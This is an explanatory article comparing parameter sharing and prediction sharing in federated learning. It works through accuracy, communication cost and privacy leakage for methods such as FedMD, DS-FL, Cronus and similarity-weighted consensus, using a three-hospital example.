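# Sharing predictions instead of model parameters in collaborative learning: what it protects and what it leaks

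## Training together without pooling data

In collaborative learning, which most papers call federated learning, several organisations or devices train machine-learning models together without sharing their data. Instead, they exchange something computed from the data. In the best-known form, they send their models' parameters. In another form, they send only their models' predictions on a common set of examples.

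Hospitals are the usual example. A typical US hospital may have only dozens of MRI images of a particular disease, and experts have to annotate each one (Li and Wang, 2019, *FedMD*). That is very little data for training a neural network. Ten hospitals together might have enough, but someone would have to hold the combined data. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same difficulty with financial records: an intruder may break into the central server, its owner may be untrustworthy, and privacy law may forbid the transfer. Many organisations decide not to share their data, so the model is never built.

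### Sending the model instead of the scans

A neural network contains many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit the labels, and the gradient gives the direction and amount of each weight's change in one step. In parameter sharing, participants send these weights or gradients to one another, usually through a server.

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. With hospitals it would run like this. The server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains its copy for a few passes over its own scans and returns the changed weights. The server averages what comes back, sends out the average as the new starting model, and the round begins again.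 When all $K$ hospitals take part, the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the weights from hospital $k$, $n_k$ for the number of its scans and $n$ for the number of scans overall. If one hospital has 60 scans and returns 0.5 for some weight, and another has 40 and returns 1.0, the new value is 0.7.

Averaging weights only works if everyone uses the same network design, because otherwise the weights don't correspond. The networks' starting weights also matter. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The averaged network fitted the full training set better than either original when both had started from the same random weights, but it was a bad model when they had started from different ones.

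Each participant's data stays in place, but the weights it shares depend on that data. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. This is true, but an update can still reveal private data. They noted that in a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Because the server receives each participant's update separately, NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* warns that plain federated averaging does not keep a participant's contribution private from whoever runs the server.

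### Learning from another model's predictions

Prediction sharing rests on a different technique, distillation: training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a teacher sorts brain scans into tumour, cyst and healthy. For each scan it first computes one raw score per class, the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

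$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. For a scan with logits 4, 2 and 0 the results are:

| | Tumour | Cyst | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities at $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Probabilities at $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Each of these rows is a soft label, while the hard label is just "tumour". Another scan with logits 4, 0 and 2 has the same hard label, but its runner-up is "healthy" instead of "cyst", and only the soft label shows that difference.

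Soft labels can make a student network much more accurate. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network on handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one number, its built-in bias against answering "3".

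The teacher's training data had included 3s, and its soft labels on other digits carried enough information about 3s for a student to recognise them. This is why prediction sharing can work at all, and also a reason to be careful with it. The images used for distillation don't need labels, since the teacher supplies them.

The hospitals can agree on a shared set of scans that nobody needs to protect, usually without labels. Each hospital trains a model on its private scans, runs it on the shared set and sends the predictions to a server, as logits or probabilities. The server combines the predictions for each scan into a consensus label, most simply by averaging. Each hospital then trains its model to match the consensus labels and returns to its private scans for the next round. No weights leave any hospital, so the models can differ in design and starting point. The messages can also be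 far smaller than a full set of parameters. For 5,000 shared scans and three classes, a hospital sends 15,000 numbers, while one of the small networks in McMahan and colleagues' digit experiments had 1,663,370 parameters. The shared set must resemble the hospitals' task closely enough for the predictions on it to be informative.

Prediction sharing combines older ideas. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) had two classifiers label web pages for each other. One used the words on a page and the other used the words in links pointing to it, and each added the pages it classified most confidently to a common training set. With 12 labeled pages to start from, this cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%. The aim was to make use of unlabeled pages, which were easier to get than labeled ones, and privacy played no part. Papernot, Abadi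 and colleagues (2016) designed their method to protect privacy. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, they trained teacher models on separate portions of a sensitive dataset, then trained a student model on the teachers' noisy votes on public data. In 2019 Li and Wang had participants with differently built models exchange predictions repeatedly, and much of the later work on prediction sharing, or "federated distillation", starts from their scheme.

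### Who might be looking

Whether predictions are private depends on who receives them. The server can learn the most, because it normally receives each participant's predictions separately, with new ones every round. Another participant usually receives only the consensus labels, though it knows its own contribution to them. An outsider who has no access to the exchange may still obtain a finished model, as a customer or because a hospital publishes it. NIST treats this as a separate problem, since a trained model can leak a significant amount about its training data even if nobody intercepted any messages during training. Papernot and colleagues advise assuming the worst case, in which the outsider can inspect the model's parameters as well as query it.

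The server is commonly assumed to be "honest but curious". *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) defines such a server as one that follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it receives. The paper distinguishes it from a server that lies, for instance about which users have dropped out.

In prediction sharing, the honest-but-curious assumption covers two situations. In the first, the operator only reads the predictions it receives. In the second, which many protocols allow, the server also chooses which shared examples the participants must label in each round, so the operator can pick those whose predictions will reveal the most. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) gives its attacking server this power and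 still calls it honest but curious, since it breaks no rule. The label is fair, but it makes the server sound more passive than it is. If the participants fix the shared set and its order in advance, the operator can no longer choose the examples and can only read the predictions.

### Membership inference

The most common test for leakage is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership can be sensitive even though the attacker already has the record. If the training data came from patients in a study of one disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about genomic and financial datasets.

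Researchers set the test up as a game in which a challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to present a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker computes a score for the record and answers "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence in the correct label, since models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. This signal is crude because an easy record gets high confidence whether or not it was in the training set. Stronger attacks correct for this by training imitation models with and without the record and checking which group the real model resembles.

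Lowering the threshold catches more members (raising the true positive rate) but also wrongly flags more non-members (raising the false positive rate). The first of the two usual measures is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The second measure is the true positive rate when the false positive rate is held at 1% or lower. At a 1% false positive rate, guessing gives a true positive rate of 1%.

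*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented example to show why average accuracy is misleading. One attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first is a serious privacy breach for one user in a thousand, while the second is useless. The area under the ROC curve has the same weakness, because it mostly reflects thresholds at which the attack flags so many non-members as members that a positive result means little.

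This happens with real models too. Carlini and colleagues tried the simple confidence attack on an image classifier, and it reached 60% accuracy but identified no members when the false-positive rate was held at 0.1%. The attack was good at recognising records that had not been in the training set.

The strict measure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, is therefore more useful for judging the risk to the most exposed records, such as the one patient with a rare combination of findings. If an attack finds 10% of members at a 1% false positive rate, then among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members it flags 110 records as members, 100 of them correctly. The share of correct flags still depends on the mix of candidates. With 100,000 non-members, the same attack would flag 1,000 records wrongly and still only 100 correctly. A low result is also weaker evidence than a high one,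 since it shows only that this particular attack failed. Niu and colleagues report a method that raises the true positive rate at low false positive rates by over 25% compared with strong earlier attacks, so figures from older tests may understate the leakage.

### Limits that do not depend on the attack

Differential privacy replaces the test with a mathematical guarantee. It applies to procedures that involve chance, such as training with added noise. Take two datasets that differ in a single record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the procedure produces an output in $S$ from one dataset, and $p_2$ the probability that it does so from the other. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, whichever such datasets and whichever $S$ one picks,

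$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_2 + \delta$$

Adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. This factor is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$, and nearly 3,000 when $\varepsilon = 8$.

The formula limits how well membership inference can work. Let $S$ be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member". If the output falls in $S$ 1% of the time when the record is absent, it can do so at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times 1% of the time, plus $\delta$, when the record is present. For $\varepsilon = 1$, this caps the true positive rate at about 2.7% for any attack, including future ones. Above an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 4.6, the cap exceeds 100% and rules out almost nothing at a 1% false positive rate, although real attacks may still be much less successful than the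 formula allows.

Privacy losses add up with every release. Papernot and colleagues give the extreme case of an earlier scheme with an $\varepsilon$ of more than 2 for each of 300,000 parameters. By simple addition, the total is over 600,000, which guarantees no meaningful privacy. A guarantee for single records also does not hide facts about the whole collection, such as the share of a hospital's scans that show tumours. Claims of differential privacy therefore need checking, and *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's official guidance for doing so.

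Secure aggregation protects something else. It is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the participants' messages and nothing further about any one of them. In the basic version from Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Say three hospitals hold the values 3, 5 and 9, and the pairs have agreed on 40, 17 and 62. The first hospital sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, the second 5 − 40 + 62 = 27, and the third 9 − 17 − 62 = −70. The server adds these up and gets 17, the correct total, because all the random numbers cancel. (The real protocol uses remainder arithmetic, so that the size of a message gives nothing away, and has extra steps for participants who drop out.)

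Secure aggregation suits federated averaging well because the server needs only sums, as *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) notes. Averaging logits also requires only a sum, so participants could send predictions the same way, unless the server's rule for combining them requires comparing one participant with another. But secure aggregation doesn't limit what the total reveals. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own message from the sum and recover the other's exactly.

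## One round of prediction sharing through a server

Most prediction-sharing methods with a server follow the same sequence. They differ in what the participants do before the first round and in how the server combines the predictions. Shi and colleagues write the common part as a single algorithm. For the hospitals it runs like this:

1. Each hospital trains its model on its private labeled scans.
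2. The server picks some scans from the shared set, often a random 5,000, and tells the hospitals which ones.
3. Each hospital runs its model on these scans and uploads the predictions.
4. The server combines the predictions for each scan into a consensus label.
5. The server sends the consensus labels to all the hospitals.
6. Each hospital trains its model to reproduce the consensus labels, and the next round starts at step 1.

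Steps 1 and 6 both need a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In step 1 this is usually cross-entropy. If hospital $k$'s model gives the correct label $y$ of a scan $x$ the probability $p_k(y \mid x)$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_k(y \mid x)$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most.

In step 6 there are no correct labels, and the loss measures the distance from the consensus instead. Hospitals that exchange logits can use the mean absolute difference between the consensus logits $Z(x)$ and their own logits $z_k(x)$, taken over the set $S$ of selected scans:

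$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \lvert Z(x) - z_k(x) \rvert$$

Hospitals that exchange probabilities can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree exactly. With $P(c \mid x)$ for the consensus probability of class $c$, it is

$$L = \sum_{x \in S} \sum_c P(c \mid x) \log \frac{P(c \mid x)}{p_k(c \mid x)}$$

Some methods use cross-entropy here too, with the consensus label in place of the correct one. This trains the model the same way, because the two formulas differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the hospital's model.

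Each participant trains on its private data before every upload. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, each participant made 20 passes over its private data in the first round and 5 in each later round, with 10 passes over the consensus labels in between. The repeated private training brings new knowledge into the consensus. It also matters for the attacks described later, because every upload comes from a model that has just been trained on private data.

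### FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus

Li and Wang designed FedMD for a shared set that has labels. Before the first round, each participant trains its model on the shared set until it stops improving, and then on its private data. The private sets in their experiments were tiny, in some cases three images per class, so the models needed the head start. The server then takes a plain average of the $K$ participants' logits:

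$$Z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k(x)$$

The server can also give some participants more weight than others. Li and Wang did this once to slightly reduce the influence of two weak models.

The hardest test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the shared set. The private images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 broad groups. Each participant's training images covered only one class from each group, but its network had to recognise the whole group. A participant whose only large carnivores were wolves, for example, had to classify lions as large carnivores too, and its network could learn this only from the others. Across all the tests, ten differently built networks gained 20% in accuracy on average. Their final accuracy was usually a few percent below what the same networks reached when trained on everyone's pooled data.

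DS-FL works without labels on the shared set. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020), in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, have the participants send probabilities, which they call "logits". The server averages these probabilities and then sharpens the result, using the softmax function with a low temperature. If $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$, the consensus label is

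$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\bar p_c / T)}{\sum_j \exp(\bar p_j / T)}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

The purpose is to lower the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature to increase the probabilities of a confident teacher model's second- and third-ranked classes. By contrast, the average prediction of many poorly trained models is often already spread too evenly to show which class is right.

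Itahara and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, most of whom held only two of the ten classes. On clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, with 20,000 shared images, sharpening raised the best accuracy from 65.6% to 78.7%. On handwritten digits, which are easier, plain averaging reached 98.6% and sharpening 98.1%, but sharpening reached 97% with less than a quarter of the traffic.

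The temperature is hard to set. Azuma, Nishio and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation*, call the rule unstable because its effect depends heavily on how spread out the average already is. This happens because the formula uses differences between probabilities, which can never exceed 1. With ten classes and $T = 0.5$, the rule flattens even an average that puts all its probability on one class, reducing that class to 45%, since $e^2/(e^2+9) = 0.45$. Itahara and colleagues had seen this effect in their own tests, where $T = 0.5$ gave a higher entropy than plain averaging and slowed training. Azuma and colleagues replace the temperature with a control based on ratios.

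*Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) is mainly a defense against poisoning, in which participants send harmful updates on purpose. It also uses an unlabeled shared set and probabilities, but its server computes a robust mean. For each shared example, the server finds the direction in which the participants' predictions vary most, drops the predictions farthest from the mean along that direction, repeats this once, and averages the rest. The participants then train on their private data and the newly labeled shared data together, which combines steps 6 and 1.

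Robust means work much better on predictions than on weights, because the number of participants they need grows with the length of the vectors they average. A prediction for one example has ten numbers, while a network may have a million weights. In a CIFAR-10 test with 16 honest and 15 malicious participants, the strongest attack that Chang and colleagues tried lowered the accuracy of Cronus from 80.1% to 78.0%. A single malicious participant lowered the accuracy of federated averaging from 88.4% to 11.3%. But the robust mean weakens privacy because it needs each participant's separate predictions, which rules out secure aggregation.

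### The same predictions under different rules

Suppose three hospitals each predict the label of one shared scan. Hospital A treats many tumour patients, while B and C have seen very few.

| | Tumour | Cyst | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hospital B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Hospital C | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Average of logits, turned into probabilities | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
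| Average of probabilities, sharpened at $T=0.1$ | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plain average of the tumour column is (0.90 + 0.35 + 0.25)/3 = 0.50. To sharpen the average, the server divides the three averaged values by 0.1, which gives 5, 3.5 and 1.5, then takes exponentials, which gives 148.4, 33.1 and 4.5. These add up to 186.0, so the new tumour value is 148.4/186.0 = 0.80. The entropy falls from 1.00 to 0.58.

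*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) uses a majority vote in its method, FedCT. Here a majority vote would give "cyst", because B and C both rank it first, whereas averaging favours "tumour" because A is far more confident. If the scan does show a tumour, A's confidence comes from experience and the vote is wrong. But A may lean towards "tumour" on every scan because it sees so many tumours. In that case the vote may be right, and sharpening has made a wrong label more confident. The server can't determine which is the case from these three predictions.

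A robust mean has a related weakness. Participant A is the outlier here, so a rule that drops outliers would drop A first. Such a rule means little with only three participants, but even in a larger group, the only participant who knows a class can look like an attacker.

### Why label skew weakens the consensus

The example depends on label skew, the degree to which participants hold different mixes of classes. A model trained without any data from a class can't recognise it, but step 3 requires a prediction for every selected example, so the model usually predicts one of the classes it was trained on.

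In an example with ten classes and ten participants, each participant holds data for two classes, and two participants have photographs of dogs. Shown a new photograph of a dog, these two answer "dog" and the other eight answer something else. If the wrong answers spread evenly, the average gives "dog" 0.20 and every other class about 0.09. Its entropy is 2.26, close to the maximum of 2.30. Itahara and colleagues measured entropies above 2.0 early in training with skewed digit data. A model learns very little from such labels. Sharpening at $T=0.1$ only raises "dog" from 0.20 to 0.25 in this example. In a majority vote, three participants who all answer "cat" would outvote the two who answer "dog".

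Abourayya and colleagues suspect that a useful consensus requires every participant to reach some minimum accuracy on every class. In their most skewed test, a method that shares soft labels reached 55.8% accuracy, while federated averaging reached 73.5%. With milder skew, the gap was much smaller. Federated averaging has an advantage under heavy skew because no participant has to label examples from classes it has never seen.

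### Accuracy compared with training alone

Shi and colleagues ran all three designs under the same conditions, so their results are the most useful for comparing the designs. They split the private data (40,000 images for CIFAR-10) among ten participants and used another 10,000 images as the shared set. They controlled the label skew with alpha, a parameter of the Dirichlet distribution from which they drew each participant's mix of classes. At alpha = 10 the mixes are fairly even, and at 0.1 most of a participant's data comes from a few classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

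| Private data | Alpha | Alone | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.59 | 76.61 | 71.31 | 70.81 |
| | 1 | 46.06 | 75.38 | 68.45 | 67.90 |
| | 0.1 | 22.75 | 60.55 | 45.01 | 42.24 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the shared set | 10 | 53.24 | 72.34 | 69.54 | 68.42 |
| | 1 | 45.49 | 68.41 | 65.90 | 64.26 |
| | 0.1 | 23.31 | 49.89 | 43.55 | 43.43 |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 10 | 39.31 | 67.72 | 64.21 | 62.92 |
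| | 1 | 33.37 | 62.91 | 57.02 | 56.49 |
| | 0.1 | 20.45 | 41.02 | 38.48 | 37.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 78.80 | 88.68 | 87.96 | 87.62 |
| | 1 | 69.35 | 87.98 | 85.25 | 84.98 |
| | 0.1 | 19.58 | 80.62 | 52.45 | 56.34 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 10 | 82.56 | 94.58 | 88.35 | 88.62 |
| | 1 | 72.73 | 94.01 | 86.83 | 89.65 |
| | 0.1 | 52.18 | 91.80 | 72.55 | 67.34 |

Every design beat training alone in every row. On CIFAR-10, FedMD raised accuracy from 54.59% to 76.61% with little skew and from 22.75% to 60.55% with strong skew. The second gain is larger mostly because a model trained alone on a few classes does poorly on a test that covers all ten. The final accuracy with strong skew is still much lower than with little skew. In the strong-skew row, DS-FL and Cronus roughly doubled the accuracy of training alone, but their models still got more than half of the test images wrong.

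FedMD came first in all 15 rows, probably in large part because its shared set was labeled. In the CIFAR-10 rows, each participant had 4,000 private images on average, and FedMD also trained it on 10,000 labeled shared images from the same ten classes before the first exchange. DS-FL and Cronus used those shared images without their labels. When the shared images came from CIFAR-100, which has none of the CIFAR-10 classes, FedMD's lead over DS-FL shrank from 5.3 points to 2.8 at alpha = 10 and from 15.5 to 6.3 at alpha = 0.1. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because changing the images also made DS-FL slightly worse, and labels from other classes can still help a network learn useful features.

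The table has one "alone" figure for all three designs, so that figure presumably leaves out FedMD's training on public labels. A fairer baseline for FedMD would be its accuracy just before the first exchange. Li and Wang used that baseline and found an average gain of 20%, so the exchange itself clearly helps. But their private sets were so small that almost any outside information would have helped. In *Preserving Privacy in Federated Learning with Ensemble Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation*, Gong, Sharma and colleagues ran a related check of their own method on chest X-rays, with a small labeled public set and positive cases spread unevenly over five participants. They found that the public labels explained little of the result. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, averaged over diagnoses, a model trained only on the public images scored 68.6%, the participants' own models averaged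 77.2%, and the model distilled from all of them reached 80.9%.

Training alone is an easy baseline to beat, and prediction sharing's results against federated averaging are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, Chang and colleagues measured accuracies of 66.8% for training alone, 80.1% for Cronus, 88.4% for federated averaging and 90.2% for a model trained on the pooled data. Gong and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, found FedMD slightly more accurate than federated averaging, with 80.4% against 78.6% at alpha = 1. In Itahara and colleagues' tests, DS-FL was more accurate than federated averaging on clothing images (78.7% against 76.3%) but less accurate on film reviews (78.7% against 83.4%). Prediction sharing can therefore match parameter sharing, but whether it does so on a particular task has to be tested.

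### How much traffic it saves

Lower traffic is the other common argument for sharing predictions. Take 10,000 shared examples, ten classes and a network of 669,706 parameters, a case that Abourayya and colleagues report. In one round, each participant uploads:

| Message | Contents | Size | Times smaller than the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 669,706 numbers of 32 bits | 2.68 MB | – |
| Soft labels | 100,000 numbers of 32 bits | 400 kB | 6.7 |
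| Hard labels, one bit per class | 100,000 bits | 12.5 kB | 214 |
| Hard labels, as 4-bit class numbers | 40,000 bits | 5 kB | 536 |

Abourayya and colleagues give the factor of 214. Most of that saving comes from switching to hard labels, as soft labels at full precision reduce traffic by less than a factor of 7. Much larger savings reported with soft labels come from using bigger networks or fewer examples. With a network of 2.76 million parameters and only 1,000 examples per round, Itahara and colleagues cut the traffic per round for 100 participants from 1.1 GB to 4 MB. To reach 75% accuracy on clothing images, federated averaging needed 15.6 GB in total and DS-FL needed 0.10 GB. Well over half of the DS-FL traffic came from sending the 20,000 shared images to the participants at the start. With large medical scans, this initial transfer could be far larger.

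At equal precision, soft labels are smaller than weights as long as the number of shared examples times the number of classes is below the number of parameters. For the network in the table, the limit is about 67,000 examples with ten classes and 6,700 with a hundred. Gong and colleagues measured data use on both sides of such a limit, over 100 rounds with 20 participants. FedMD used 6.24 GB on CIFAR-10, compared with 58 GB for federated averaging. On CIFAR-100, FedMD used 160 GB, compared with 63 GB for federated averaging. Having ten times as many classes explains most of the increase in FedMD's data use, and a larger shared set presumably explains the rest.

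Sharing predictions saves less traffic for language models that generate text, because each "class" is a token (a word or piece of a word) and there are tens of thousands of them. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, calculate the traffic for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One next-token prediction for each of 2,048 shared texts comes to 393 MiB per participant per round at 32 bits. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, or some 475 MiB, so sharing predictions saves little. With predictions at two positions in each text, the upload would be larger than the model, and a long text has hundreds of positions. Parameter sharing can also use much less traffic than these figures suggest, since participants who adapt an existing language model often train and send only a small set of its parameters. *Federated Fine-Tuning of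 LLMs* therefore rates prediction sharing as most efficient for classification, and the 2025 comparison counts text generation among its weaker cases. Message size depends on the size of the output, so a language model that only sorts texts into a few categories still produces short messages.

Several methods reduce the traffic. Chang and colleagues used a random 2,000 of their 10,000 shared examples in each round, and accuracy on shopping records fell only from 89.6% to 88.4%. Azuma and colleagues store consensus labels and reuse them in later rounds, which cuts traffic by up to half. For language models, *Communication-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning over Wireless Networks* (2025) proposes sending only the highest logits, with the number depending on the state of the connection. Dubey and Huo send all the logits but use 8 bits for each. Rounding them on a fixed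 scale raised the trained model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 40.5 to 145 in the first round. When they centered each set of logits and added a random offset before rounding, which the server later subtracted, they found no detectable loss of quality at a quarter of the traffic. However, when all participants used the same network design, averaging their parameters still gave a more accurate model.

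## Networks of learners without a server

A server needs an operator that all participants trust, and competing companies or hospitals in different countries may not find one. They can send their predictions directly to one another instead. Each participant then combines the predictions itself, so it has to decide how much weight to give each of the others.

Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, designed a method for participants who can all reach one another. Each participant first trains alone for a few rounds. After that, a round has four steps:

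1. Each participant runs its model on the unlabeled shared set and sends its soft labels to all the others.
2. It compares the soft labels it receives with its own, and from this gives every participant, including itself, a trust weight.
3. It averages all the soft labels using these weights. The results are its "pseudo-labels".
4. It trains on its private data and the pseudo-labels together.

If $\hat y_j$ stands for participant $j$'s soft labels and $w_{ij}$ for participant $i$'s trust in participant $j$, the pseudo-labels of participant $i$ are

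$$\psi_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\hat y_j$$

A participant's weights add up to one, and trust need not be mutual. Each participant therefore has its own version of the consensus label until they all agree. In step 4 it minimises

$$L(f_i(X_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dist}(f_i(X^*), \psi_i)$$

The first term is the error of its model $f_i$ on its private examples $X_i$ with labels $y_i$. The second is the disagreement between the model's predictions on the shared set $X^*$ and the pseudo-labels. For classification, Fan and colleagues measure this disagreement with cross-entropy. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

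### How three hospitals reach agreement

The repeated averaging comes from a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, which describes how a panel of experts can arrive at a common opinion. Take hospitals A, B and C again, which give one scan tumour probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.25, and suppose they trust each other as follows:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
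| Hospital A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hospital B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hospital C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

B's first pseudo-label is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.495. If every model learns its pseudo-label exactly and the weights stay the same, the probabilities develop like this:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.660 | 0.495 | 0.465 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
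| 3 | 0.566 | 0.552 | 0.549 |
| Limit | 0.557 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

The gap between the highest and lowest values shrinks to 30% of its previous size each round. The values converge to 3/7 of A's starting value plus 2/7 each of B's and C's, so A has more influence than B or C. The hospitals would reach 0.557 whether or not the scan shows a tumour, so their agreement is not by itself evidence that the label is right.

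### When the predictions converge

Fan and colleagues prove that the participants' predictions on the shared set converge to the same values under three conditions. All trust weights must be positive, and each participant's weights must add up to one (a "positive, row-stochastic" matrix). The models must be flexible enough to fit their training data with no error. Finally, the participants' data must not give different labels to the same input. If one hospital labels a finding a cyst and another labels the same finding a tumour, no common prediction can fit both hospitals' data.

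The last two conditions let every model reproduce its pseudo-labels exactly without getting its private examples wrong. A round of training then amounts to one multiplication,

$$\Psi^{(t)} = W^{(t)}\,\Psi^{(t-1)}$$

where $\Psi$ holds everyone's predictions and $W$ the trust weights. Multiplying by positive weights pulls the predictions together, as in the example.

The proof has a small gap. It requires positive weights, but weights that change from round to round must also stay above some fixed positive minimum. Suppose two participants give each other a weight of 0.1 in the first round, 0.01 in the second, 0.001 in the third and so on. Every weight is positive, yet about 78% of their original disagreement remains forever. Under the other conditions, Fan and colleagues' trust rule keeps the weights above such a minimum, so the result still holds for their method.

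The theorem covers only the shared set, so models can agree there and differ everywhere else. For example, the functions $x$ and $x^3$ have the same values at −1, 0 and 1, but at 2 they give 2 and 8. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with three participants who each have 50 noisy measurements of the curve $0.5x^3 + 0.3x^2 - 5x + 4$, centred on −2, 0 and 2 respectively. The shared set is 50 evenly spaced points between −4 and 4. Each participant fits a polynomial of degree four and gives everyone a trust weight of 1/3. After 20 rounds, their predictions on the shared points had converged, but their parameters still differed, as did their fitted curves over a wider range.

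That agreement can only have been approximate, since two different polynomials of degree four meet at no more than four points. A degree-four curve also can't pass through 50 noisy measurements, so the example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's condition of an error-free fit. It still shows how expertise can spread when all participants are trusted equally. Where a participant had plenty of data, its private measurements held its curve in place, so it pulled the pseudo-labels towards its own predictions, and it followed the others where it had little data.

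### Trust based on similarity

No participant knows the correct labels of the shared set, so none can check directly who is right. Fan and colleagues have each participant use its own predictions as the reference:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_k \gamma_{ik}}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in X^*} \frac{1}{H(f_i(x))}\cdot\frac{\langle f_i(x), f_j(x)\rangle}{\lVert f_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert}$$

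Here $n$ is the number of shared examples. The last fraction is the cosine similarity of two soft labels, which is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when nearly all their probability is on different classes. $H$ is the entropy of participant $i$'s own prediction, so the examples the participant is most confident about count the most.

This rule gives more weight to predictions that agree with each other, even if they are wrong. In the earlier example, the cosine similarity between the hospitals' predictions for all three classes is 0.93 for B and C, 0.58 for A and B, and 0.49 for A and C. From this scan alone, B would give A a weight of 0.23, C 0.37 and itself 0.40. If the hospitals' weights stayed fixed, A would contribute about 30% of the consensus, less than with equal weights. But A may well be the only one that is right, because it has many tumour patients.

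Participants that make the same mistake also give each other high weights. If six of ten hospitals use a scanner that makes cysts look like tumours, their models will resemble one another, and the other four hospitals will lose influence. The entropy term doesn't solve this, since a model can be confidently wrong about classes it has never seen. Fan and colleagues justify the term by assuming that a good participant's similarity to a bad one is relatively lower on examples where the good one is confident. Their proof that a single bad participant will have the least influence on the consensus assumes that all the others already trust it least, so it doesn't show whether similarity identifies the bad participant.

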